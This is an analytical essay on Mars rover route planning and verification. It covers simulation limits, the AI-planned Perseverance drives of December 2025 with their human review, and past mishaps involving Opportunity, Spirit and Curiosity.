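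Soil is harder still to model, because its strength does not appear in a height map. An older JPL simulator, ROAMS, modelled how wheels interact with the ground, along with the rover's batteries and navigation software, according to Tech Briefs. Tech Briefs' *Artemis* describes a later simulator, which researchers at MIT, Washington University and JPL built specifically to predict how a rover moves over different soils. The user enters a command, such as driving forward three feet, and the simulator calculates the motion from the soil and the slope.

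The team compared Artemis with paths that rovers had driven on Mars, and AIwire (2013) reports that the simulated rovers behaved much like the real ones. This is good evidence for the physics, but the team already knew the outcome of those drives. Before a new drive, someone still has to specify the soil in the model. Even earlier tracks over the same ground may not show how the soil will behave. On sol 548, Perseverance slipped by 65.5% on a sandy ripple it had crossed with much less slip four months before. At that rate, the rover moves about 35 centimetres for each metre its wheels turn.

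Errors in the rover's estimated position can matter as much as errors in the terrain data. If the estimate is two metres off, every waypoint and keep-out zone shifts by two metres relative to the real ground. A simulation that starts the rover at the estimated position will not reveal this. Engineers could repeat the simulation from several positions within the estimate's likely error, and reject a route that is safe from only one of them.

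The simulated rover also differs from the real one in wear. Simulated motors can stay new forever, and the rover on Earth has its own history of use. Engineers can update a friction value in the simulation when data from Mars show higher motor currents, but they can make such updates only for parts whose condition is visible in the telemetry.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

Perseverance's drives on sols 1707 and 1709 tested these methods on a new kind of input, waypoints chosen by a vision-language model, which can analyse images as well as text. JPL led the demonstration with the AI company Anthropic, using Anthropic's Claude models (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

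The two detailed accounts of the drives come from JPL and Anthropic. JPL is responsible for the rover and has an interest in presenting its demonstration well, while Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model. The accounts agree on the main events but differ in several details.

| Subject | JPL | Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* |
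|---|---|---|
| Input | HiRISE images and slope data, "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on" | Overhead images, but no ground-level images of the route |
| Output | A continuous path with waypoints | Waypoints and commands in Rover Markup Language |
| Purpose of the simulation | To ensure compatibility with the flight software | To check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards |
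| Human changes | None mentioned | Minor changes, including one near sand ripples |
| Time saved | No figure | Engineers expect to halve route planning |

Anthropic writes that JPL's engineers first collected data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to the model through Claude Code, a tool in which it can write and run software. The model then examined the orbital images and slope data. According to JPL, it identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples before generating the path.

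Anthropic says that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. The two drives would need about 21 and 25 segments of that length. JPL's human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. The revision may have improved the route, but it was not an independent check, because the same model used the same images.

Claude then wrote commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based format that JPL first developed for Spirit and Opportunity. In this format, a missing coordinate or an unknown command name would be a syntax error, which software can reject without any data about Mars.

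The engineers then ran the drive commands through what JPL calls a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover. Anthropic describes it as a simulation the mission uses every day. Neither names the software, but SSim would fit both descriptions, and the Workstation Testset might too.

Human reviewers also examined the route, using ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These showed more clearly where rippled sand bordered a narrow passage, and according to Anthropic, the rover planners divided the route more precisely there. JPL's statement that the AI made a route "without the input of human route planners" can therefore describe only the first version. Its statement about using the same data as people also needs qualifying, because the reviewers had images the model did not. Anthropic has little to gain from reporting a correction to its model's work, which makes this part of its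 account more credible.

As far as Anthropic reports, the correction near the ripples came from people, not the simulation. That fits the limits of simulation described above, since a virtual rover can safely cross a corridor that is dangerous for the real one if the terrain map misplaces the edges of the sand or treats the sand as firm ground.

Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) also reports manual changes and places them after the simulation. If that order is correct, the team should have simulated the changed commands again, because even a small change to a waypoint can alter the rover's path or introduce a mistake. The published accounts do not mention a second simulation.

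### Who steered between the waypoints

In both drives, AutoNav, the rover's own navigation software, chose the path to each waypoint, and Claude did not control the rover. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* includes an animation of the second drive, made from the rover's data. Black lines show the paths the rover evaluated, and blue lines show its wheel tracks. Astronomy stated that a language model both planned and executed the route, but the model only planned it, as the same article's description of AutoNav shows.

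This division of work limited the harm a bad waypoint could do. If Claude had placed one behind a boulder, AutoNav could have steered around the boulder or stopped because it found no safe path. AutoNav offered less protection against loose sand, because its height map can show the shape of a ripple, but the rover can measure how much its wheels slip only by driving on it. If a waypoint had led the rover into loose sand, the slip limits would have stopped the drive, perhaps with the wheels already in the sand.

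### What 500,000 telemetry variables count

JPL says engineers verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands, to ensure full compatibility with the flight software. These variables could include wheel positions, motor currents and the state of the software. Anthropic also gives the figure of over 500,000 but says the variables were used to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards. Astronomy repeats the claim about hazards.

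JPL's version is narrower, and JPL ran the simulation, so its version is safer to rely on. It is still unclear whether the 500,000 figure counts different quantities or repeated readings of far fewer. The second drive lasted two and a half hours (9,000 seconds), so recording just 56 quantities once a second would produce 504,000 values. It is also unclear whether "verifying" means that a program compared every value with a permitted range.

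Under either interpretation, the number does not measure how much of the terrain the team had checked for hazards. Suppose a sharp rock lies on the route but is missing from the simulator's terrain map. The virtual rover crosses flat ground, and its tilt, motor currents and wheel positions all look normal, so all 500,000 values pass. Recording them twice as often would produce a million values but would not make the simulation any more likely to reveal the rock.

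The check could still reveal a serious mistake. A command that drove the rover backwards, or a waypoint 20 metres from its intended position, would immediately change the predicted positions. An incorrect setting might produce an unexpected software state. One might expect a language model to make these errors when writing commands in a specialised format, so the simulation was a sensible test of Claude's output.

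Reviewers would need different figures to assess terrain hazards, such as how much of the route appeared in ground-level images and how large a rock could go unseen in the rest. They could also simulate the route many times with different soils and added rocks, and report how often the rover failed to finish.

### How much two successful drives can show

Both drives covered the planned route, which is good evidence that the whole process can work but weak evidence about how often it does. If each drive succeeded independently with the same probability, two successes in two drives would give 95% confidence only that this probability is above 22%.

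Of the 163 ordinary drives attempted in the first 562 sols, 148 (91%) succeeded. At that rate, two drives would both succeed about 82% of the time. The demonstration's two successes are therefore what one would expect if Claude's routes were as good as those of human planners, but slightly worse routes could easily have produced the same result. People had also corrected the routes, and AutoNav followed them in its own way, so the drives cannot show what would have happened with Claude's original waypoints.

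JPL could learn more by having Claude plan routes for hundreds of past sols, using only the data available at the time. Rover planners could then judge these routes alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The share of waypoints they moved, along with their reasons, would be a more useful measure of error than the number of completed drives.

The expected time saving also needs testing. Anthropic reports that engineers estimate Claude will halve route-planning time, but gives no measurements. Reviewing a route can take nearly as long as planning one if the reviewer has to understand the reason for every waypoint, but it may take much less time if software has already removed the simpler errors.

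There is little sign that this method has become routine. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes, but this may refer to the December drives. On 12 October, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints that rover planners on Earth select.

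According to the same article, the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its total distance, which by then was over 45 kilometres. This is higher than the three quarters that Maimone and colleagues gave for the standard driving mode, probably because it also counts drives in which AutoNav mapped the ground but did not choose the path. Verma and colleagues' figures for the first 562 sols show the same difference. AutoNav evaluated 88% of the distance, and the rover drove 76% in the mode that lets AutoNav change the route.

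### Language models paired with simulators

Later research has given language models other roles in planning. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) use a conventional planner to choose the route. Their language model answers scientists' questions about the plan and can rerun the planner under new conditions, but it cannot override the result.

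The planner plans a 24-hour visit to a scientific site on the Moon, modelled on VIPER's mission. The rover must drill at three places, and each hole takes five and a half hours. This leaves seven and a half hours for driving and for surveying at least 190 metres of ground. The rover's speed is uncertain, partly because the low Sun interferes with its cameras in some directions.

A scientist might ask whether there is time to visit another point. The assistant can add the point, call the planner, and simulate the new plan repeatedly with different speeds. It reports how often the rover finishes everything in time, and the times within which 50%, 90% and 99% of the runs finish. The planner and the simulation depend on the same kind of speed estimates, so the risk figures will be wrong if the real rover is slower than those estimates allow.

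Ho and colleagues found that 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output, which they call an improvement of nearly 65% over the same language model without tools. The unaided model was therefore faithful about 55% of the time if the improvement is relative, or about 26% if it is in percentage points. The tools helped a great deal in either case, but about one answer in eleven still misrepresented the plan. If errors are independent, a scientist who asked ten questions would have a 61% chance of receiving at least one such answer. The planner's output would still be correct, so the team could catch the error by reading the numbers directly.

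*OrbitTAMP* gives the language model a larger part in making the plan, but the model does not produce the final trajectory. An operator might tell a spacecraft to approach a target slowly, circle it twice and then move 50 metres away. The language model first converts the instruction into a partial specification and marks what is missing, such as the exact speed meant by "slowly". Later stages arrange the manoeuvres, generate waypoints and calculate a trajectory that respects orbital dynamics. An engineer can check each stage separately and see that the speed is missing before later stages depend on it. In the December drives, Claude produced the waypoints directly, so reviewers had to judge them from the images and the simulation.

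Letting such models guide the rover as it moves is harder. *OWLS* (2026) tested a navigation system based on vision-language models in simulated Martian and lunar terrain, with a target only ten metres away. A simulated Perseverance reached the target in 58% or 60% of trials, depending on the vision-language model, compared with 23% for an earlier general-purpose navigation model. With a simulated version of the Indian lunar rover Pragyan, the new system succeeded in 75% or 77% of trials.

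Most failures were stalls. Of 42 failed Perseverance trials with one of the models, 36 ended because the rover stopped making progress and six because time ran out. A stalled rover is safer than an overturned one, but it still needs help from Earth. A 210-metre drive made of 21 ten-metre segments would need a success rate of about 99.5% per segment to have a 90% chance of finishing. The simulated terrains may have been harder than the ground Perseverance crossed in December, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that AutoNav would be difficult to replace.

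Data from past drives could improve the terrain information that all these systems rely on. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) matches Perseverance's wheel tracks to images taken before the rover drove there. A neural network then learns which kinds of ground made the suspension move more. In tests on Earth, a rover used the network's predictions to steer around large rocks, mostly on flat ground. The training data contains few examples of driving on hazardous-looking ground, because Perseverance's planners chose routes they expected to be safe. More driving of the same kind will not fill this gap.

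## Mars rover mishaps where the planning model was wrong

Between 2005 and 2014, three NASA Mars rovers had serious problems while carrying out valid commands. Opportunity and Spirit sank into sand, and Spirit never got out. Curiosity tore its wheels on sharp rocks and later had to retreat from a sandy valley. In each case, the terrain or the hardware differed from what the planners had assumed.

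People planned most of these drives. On Spirit and Opportunity, MAPGEN helped operators fit a drive into the sol, but human drivers chose how the rover would drive (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, 2007). The two rovers used AutoNav for only about 5% of their total distance (Universe Today, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, 2026). The mishaps therefore show the limits of models and checks rather than errors by automatic planners. An automatic planner with the same assumptions about the ground could have planned the same drives.

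### How a rover measures slip

Slip is the fraction of the commanded distance that a rover fails to cover:

slip = 1 − (actual distance ÷ commanded distance)

A rover told to drive 10 metres moves only 2 metres if it slips by 80%. At 100% slip, the wheels turn but the rover stays where it is. Slip can exceed 100% on a slope. In *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report slip of up to 125%, which means the rover slid back 25 centimetres for every metre it should have advanced.

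A rover that estimates its position only by counting wheel turns cannot detect slip. After the 10-metre command, its estimated position would be 8 metres ahead of its true position. If it slid sideways, it could enter a keep-out zone while its estimated position was still outside.

Visual odometry avoids this by measuring movement with cameras. On Spirit and Opportunity, it worked like this:

1. The rover took a stereo pair of images, picked out distinct features such as the corners of rocks, and calculated their positions in three dimensions.
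2. It drove at most about 60 centimetres, so that the next images would still show much of the same ground.
3. It took a second pair of images and searched for the same features.
4. It calculated its own movement from the change in their positions.

In a test on Earth, an engineering model drove 2.45 metres over rocks with up to 85% slip, and visual odometry kept the error in its estimated position below 1% of that distance. But each measurement took up to three minutes on the rovers' slow processors. Biesiadecki and colleagues give a top speed of 10 metres an hour with visual odometry, compared with 124 for a directed drive, in which the rover follows a set path without examining the terrain.

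Drivers can compromise by measuring slip only periodically. For example, the rover might check slip over the last half metre of every two metres and end the drive if it exceeds 50%. On the ground with 80% slip, the rover would move only 10 centimetres during the first measured half metre, so it would stop there.

| | No slip check | Check every 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the wheels turn | 10 m | 2 m |
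| Distance the rover moves | 2 m | 0.4 m |
| Wheel travel lost to slip | 8 m | 1.6 m |

The check limits how long the wheels can dig, though it does not prevent slip. It also needs a rule for failed measurements, because when the software finds too few features in the camera images, it keeps the estimate from the wheels, which may show good progress even if the wheels are slipping. From February 2005, drivers could limit how many failed measurements the software would accept.

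### Opportunity at Purgatory, 2005

On 26 April 2005 (sol 446), Opportunity set out on a 90-metre drive across the plains of Meridiani Planum. Drives on these plains usually began with a long blind stretch, meaning a directed drive without visual odometry (Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005, *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*).

The drivers had good reason to assume that the ground was safe, because it was nearly flat and the rover had often covered more than 150 metres in a sol, including 220 metres on sol 410. Visual odometry did not always work there because the sand had few features. Driving 90 metres with it would also have taken nine hours, and the solar panels supplied enough energy for at most four hours of driving a day.

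Opportunity's wheels began to slip nearly 40 metres into a drive, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). The rover was crossing a sand ripple about 30 centimetres tall and 2.5 metres wide, which the team later named Purgatory Dune. The standard checks during a directed drive covered the rover's tilt, suspension angles and motor currents, but not whether it was moving forward. If the rest of the drive ran as commanded, the wheels turned far enough to cover another 50 metres while the rover dug itself in. Images showed that all four corner wheels had sunk by more than a wheel's radius (Mars Daily's *Rolling, Rolling, Rolling, Oops* (2005)).

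When Opportunity got stuck, engineers used a test rover on Earth to find a way out. Opportunity's first careful attempt moved it forward 2.8 centimetres. NASA JPL reports that in eight drives over 11 days, the rover advanced 26 centimetres while its wheels turned far enough to travel 46 metres without slipping, a slip of 99.4%. It reached firmer ground in early June, after more than five weeks stuck.

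The team then introduced slip checks for Opportunity's drives. Even if every measurement took three minutes, a check every five metres would add less than an hour to a 90-metre drive. Later in June, as the rover approached the ripple again to study it, the team commanded two 25-centimetre moves with a slip limit of 30%. Visual odometry measured only 17.1 centimetres for the first, a slip of 32%, so the rover did not make the second (Mars Daily). Such a strict limit can waste a sol of driving over a small difference, but it was reasonable near a ripple that had already trapped the rover.

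In October, a check after the first five metres of a longer drive also found too much slip. The left front wheel had sunk only about 5 centimetres, and the team planned a short drive back onto rock.

Despite the checks, Opportunity got stuck again in May 2006, when it partly buried its rear wheels in another ripple field. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that the rover detected its lack of progress and ended the drive, so the other wheels dug in only slightly. However, *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports almost 24 metres of wheel spin with very little progress. If all of that happened before the rover stopped, the check came much later than it would have in the example above.

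Engineers had a model of slip before Purgatory. Maimone and colleagues write that predictions from tests on Earth agreed remarkably well with slip on the pure sand of Eagle Crater, where Opportunity landed. But slip was extremely difficult to predict on mixed ground, including low sand ripples, so a plan could agree with the model and still be unsafe there. The drivers called slip prediction "a black art", based on tests, the slope, the number of wheels on rock and the slip on recent drives.

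### Spirit at Troy, 2009

In April 2009, Spirit's drivers were taking the rover towards a mound called Von Braun. Spirit was driving backwards on five wheels because its right front wheel had failed in 2006.

Spirit's route crossed a place the team later named Troy, where a dark surface layer covered soft soil. NASA JPL describes the site as inconspicuous in an image taken before Spirit reached it. The drivers' plan depended on the surface supporting the rover.

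Spirit's left wheels broke through a thin, sulfate-rich crust over loose sand, and by 6 May the rover was stuck. Images of the churned, bright soil revealed what had happened. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, attribute the embedding to this terrain and to the rover's failed wheel, which made soil-covered slopes hard to climb and caused high slip.

The team later made a topographic map from images taken before the rover got stuck. After removing the general slope of the area, they found that the left wheels were inside a shallow depression and the right wheels were outside it (The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing*). A more careful study of the terrain might therefore have shown the depression in advance, but it would not have shown that the surface was only a weak crust.

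Engineers again practised with a test rover on Earth, but a second wheel stopped working about seven months after the crust broke. According to NASA JPL (2010), Spirit could not tilt its solar panels towards the winter Sun as it had in earlier years. It last communicated on 22 March 2010.

The rovers' software could stop a drive if the solar panels tilted too far from the Sun. That check helped a rover avoid a bad position, but Spirit needed to move to a better one. Spirit was lost to a combination of faults. It might have escaped with six working wheels, and it might have survived the winter if it had become stuck with its panels better tilted toward the Sun.

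Spirit never made another journey, so its team could not apply the lesson, but the rover did useful work where it was. Its wheels had exposed the most sulfate-rich material either rover had studied, and scientists could examine the soil layer by layer.

### Curiosity's wheels, 2013

In 2013, Curiosity drove across rocky plains towards Mount Sharp. Human rover planners chose the routes, and for some stretches the rover's navigation software assessed the terrain ahead. Most of these drives seemed to go without problems.

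Each of Curiosity's aluminium wheels is half a metre across, with raised treads called grousers. The skin between the grousers is only 0.75 millimetres thick, the thinnest that engineers could machine. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) explains that they made it this thin to save mass and reduce the forces on the suspension during landing. The engineers had seen cracks in a test rover's wheels before launch and designed the wheels to work with considerable damage, but they were wrong about how quickly that damage would grow.

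The plains contained sharp, wind-eroded rocks fixed in the bedrock. NASA found that tests before launch had not included this kind of terrain, because engineers knew little about it. A wheel can push a loose pointed rock aside or press it into the soil, but if the rock is fixed, the other five wheels can force the sixth against the point until it pierces the wheel's skin.

The software made this worse by turning all six wheels at the same speed. A wheel climbing over a rock has to travel farther than one on flat ground in the same time, so at equal speeds the wheels push and drag against one another.

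The team discovered the damage, including a tear on sol 411, in pictures. By sol 463, in November 2013, the rover had driven 4.4 kilometres and had a rip larger than any seen in tests. Limits on tilt or slip could not have revealed the problem, because the rover was still driving normally.

The team tried several remedies, and some worked better than others:

- **Shorter drives.** For a time, drives were typically under 30 metres, because it was hard to identify dangerous rocks farther away. The team also restricted AutoNav from sol 516 to sol 1781, about three and a half years.
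- **Driving backwards.** This reduced damage to the front and middle wheels, but the extra turning cancelled the benefit. The team now drives backwards only on difficult ground with a good place to turn nearby.
- **Terrain classification.** Geologists and engineers mapped the types of ground along the route and rated the expected wheel damage from 1 to 10. Sand ripples received a 1, and the roughest rock a 7 to 10.
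- **Changed wheel control.** A software update adjusted the speed of each wheel to the terrain. The team approved it for normal use on sol 1678.

Engineers also updated the damage model as they collected more measurements. After six more kilometres of driving, for example, they lowered the rating for a common type of bedrock from 6–10 to 2–6. The predictions were still too high, and the team eventually stopped using the ratings to estimate future damage.

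An earlier prediction of 14 broken grousers on a single wheel after 24 kilometres was also too pessimistic. By August 2021, the worst wheel had only three after 26.3 kilometres. Rankin and colleagues consider steering around sharp rocks the most effective remedy. They also credit the new wheel control, but say they cannot easily separate its effect from that of easier terrain.

The team has to keep monitoring the damage. To photograph the full surface of every wheel, the rover takes pictures, moves forward a fifth of a wheel turn and repeats, which takes two hours or more. In 2021 the team was doing this once every kilometre. Perseverance's wheels have a skin more than twice as thick and showed no visible damage after eight months of driving.

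### Curiosity in Hidden Valley, 2014

Because Curiosity's wheels were damaged, the team directed the rover into valleys where sand would cushion them, according to *Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover Megaripple Crossings up to Sol 710*. This reduced the risk from sharp rocks but increased the risk of slip. The later terrain ratings cover wheel damage but not slip, so sand ripples rated 1, meaning little wheel damage, can still be hard to cross.

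In August 2014, the Curiosity team planned to drive through Hidden Valley, which is about as long as a football field and has usable exits only at its two ends. They had estimated how much the rover would slip partly from a test rover's drives on sand dunes in California (Behind the Black's *Curiosity retreats from Hidden Valley*). Earlier that year, Curiosity had also crossed a 1.34-metre-high sand ridge at Dingo Gap. *Alien Aeolian Bedforms* gives the Hidden Valley ripples about one sixth of that height, or roughly 22 centimetres.

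There had been a warning on sol 672, when Curiosity was driving backwards over another series of ripples. Stein, Arvidson and colleagues (2014) report that high motor currents triggered visual odometry, which measured 77% slip and ended the drive. Visual odometry is slow, so using it only when motor currents are unusually high saves time on firm ground and still checks for slip on soft ground.

On sol 709, the ripples in Hidden Valley again caused too much slip, and the onboard check stopped the rover. It backed out on the next sol. In ripple crossings up to then, its wheels had sunk by as much as 30% of their diameter, about 15 centimetres. A sinking wheel has to push through and compact more sand, which can increase slip and make the wheel sink further.

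The rover did not get stuck, but the retreat lost some driving time and made the team reconsider its route. In *Sol 711 Update on Curiosity from MSL Scientist Lauren Edgar*, Edgar wrote that the team was studying how the wheels interacted with the sand and considering different ways to drive. Engineers later concluded that the rover had come so close to getting stuck that they should not plan more crossings of such ripple fields.

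A ripple's height was evidently a poor predictor of its danger. California's dunes were also a poor substitute for these ripples, although testing there was sensible.

### Perseverance's revised driving limits, 2026

Engineers can also use new evidence to relax a limit that is stricter than necessary. After thousands of simulations, Perseverance's team raised the permitted tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's body to 20 centimetres, according to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026). Both changes let the rover take routes that the old limits excluded.

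Simulation can check the tilt and clearance limits fairly well, because both depend mainly on the shape of the ground and the rover, though they also depend somewhat on the soil. If the wheels sank 15 centimetres, as Curiosity's did, a firmly fixed rock that would otherwise be 20 centimetres below the rover's body would be only 5 centimetres below it.

A tilt limit also gives little protection against slip. Opportunity drove on rock at 31 degrees but could not climb straight up a sandy slope of 17 degrees. A 24-degree limit would have forbidden the drive on rock and allowed the attempt on sand. Perseverance's team therefore needs separate limits for slip, and Verma lists "dynamic slip tables" among the changes. These tables presumably relate expected or permitted slip to conditions such as slope, so that the team does not have to use one figure for both firm rock and loose sand.

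The team also changed the braking software, raised the current limits for the steering motors and drove the rover across slopes. The braking change fits the earlier discovery that the rover was using its brakes more than engineers had modelled. Higher current limits let the steering motors push harder before the software stops them, which could avoid unnecessary faults on rough ground. However, a jammed wheel can also strain its motor more before the rover stops, so engineers need evidence that the hardware can tolerate the extra strain.

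### What better checks could have caught

The mishaps had several causes, and more checking on Earth would have helped with some of them more than others.

| Cause | Example | Possible check beforehand | Possible measurement on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground unlike the test data | Purgatory and Hidden Valley | Compare the route with ground where predictions have failed | Slip during the drive |
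| Hidden layer | Crust at Troy | Look for depressions or other indirect signs | Slip or sinkage once the surface breaks |
| Wear | Curiosity's wheels | Test the wheels on fixed, pointed rocks | Regular pictures of the wheels |
| Coupled faults | Spirit's failed wheels, soft sand and winter | Test whether the rover could escape with a failed wheel | Condition of each wheel and the energy supply |

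Of these mishaps, Curiosity's wheel damage was the one engineers could most easily have discovered before launch. They already understood the forces that push a wheel against a rock, and a test with fixed spikes could have shown how easily the wheel's skin tore. But earlier landing sites had given them little reason to think of testing the wheels on sharp, fixed rocks.

In the Purgatory case, a program could easily have confirmed that every long blind drive in a command sequence included a slip check, but the team adopted that practice only after the rover got stuck. The program still could not have predicted which ripple would trap the rover, because the slip had to be measured on Mars.

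The 77% slip on sol 672 was evidence that the model was unreliable on ripples, and planners could have taken it as a reason to avoid Hidden Valley. But that slip happened in a different ripple field, and the rocky alternative routes could have damaged the wheels. Driving a short way into the valley with a slip limit was a reasonable way to find out whether the model was unreliable there too, as long as the rover could still reverse.

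A check during a drive can protect a rover from a hazard that nobody predicted. In Endurance Crater, before Purgatory, Opportunity was driving away from a boulder named Wopmay when it began to slide sideways along a buried slab of rock that its drivers had not known about. They had written the sequence to stop halfway if the rover was too far from its expected position, so it stopped before the second part of the drive, which could have pushed its solar panels into the boulder.

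Such a check has to trigger while the rover can still recover. At Troy, the first sign of the hidden sand may have come only after the left wheels broke through the crust. A lower slip limit could have reduced the digging, but it could not have repaired the failed wheel or put firm ground under the others. To lower the remaining risk, the drivers would have had to choose ground the rover had already crossed safely, or test new ground with a short move that left most of its wheels on a firm surface.
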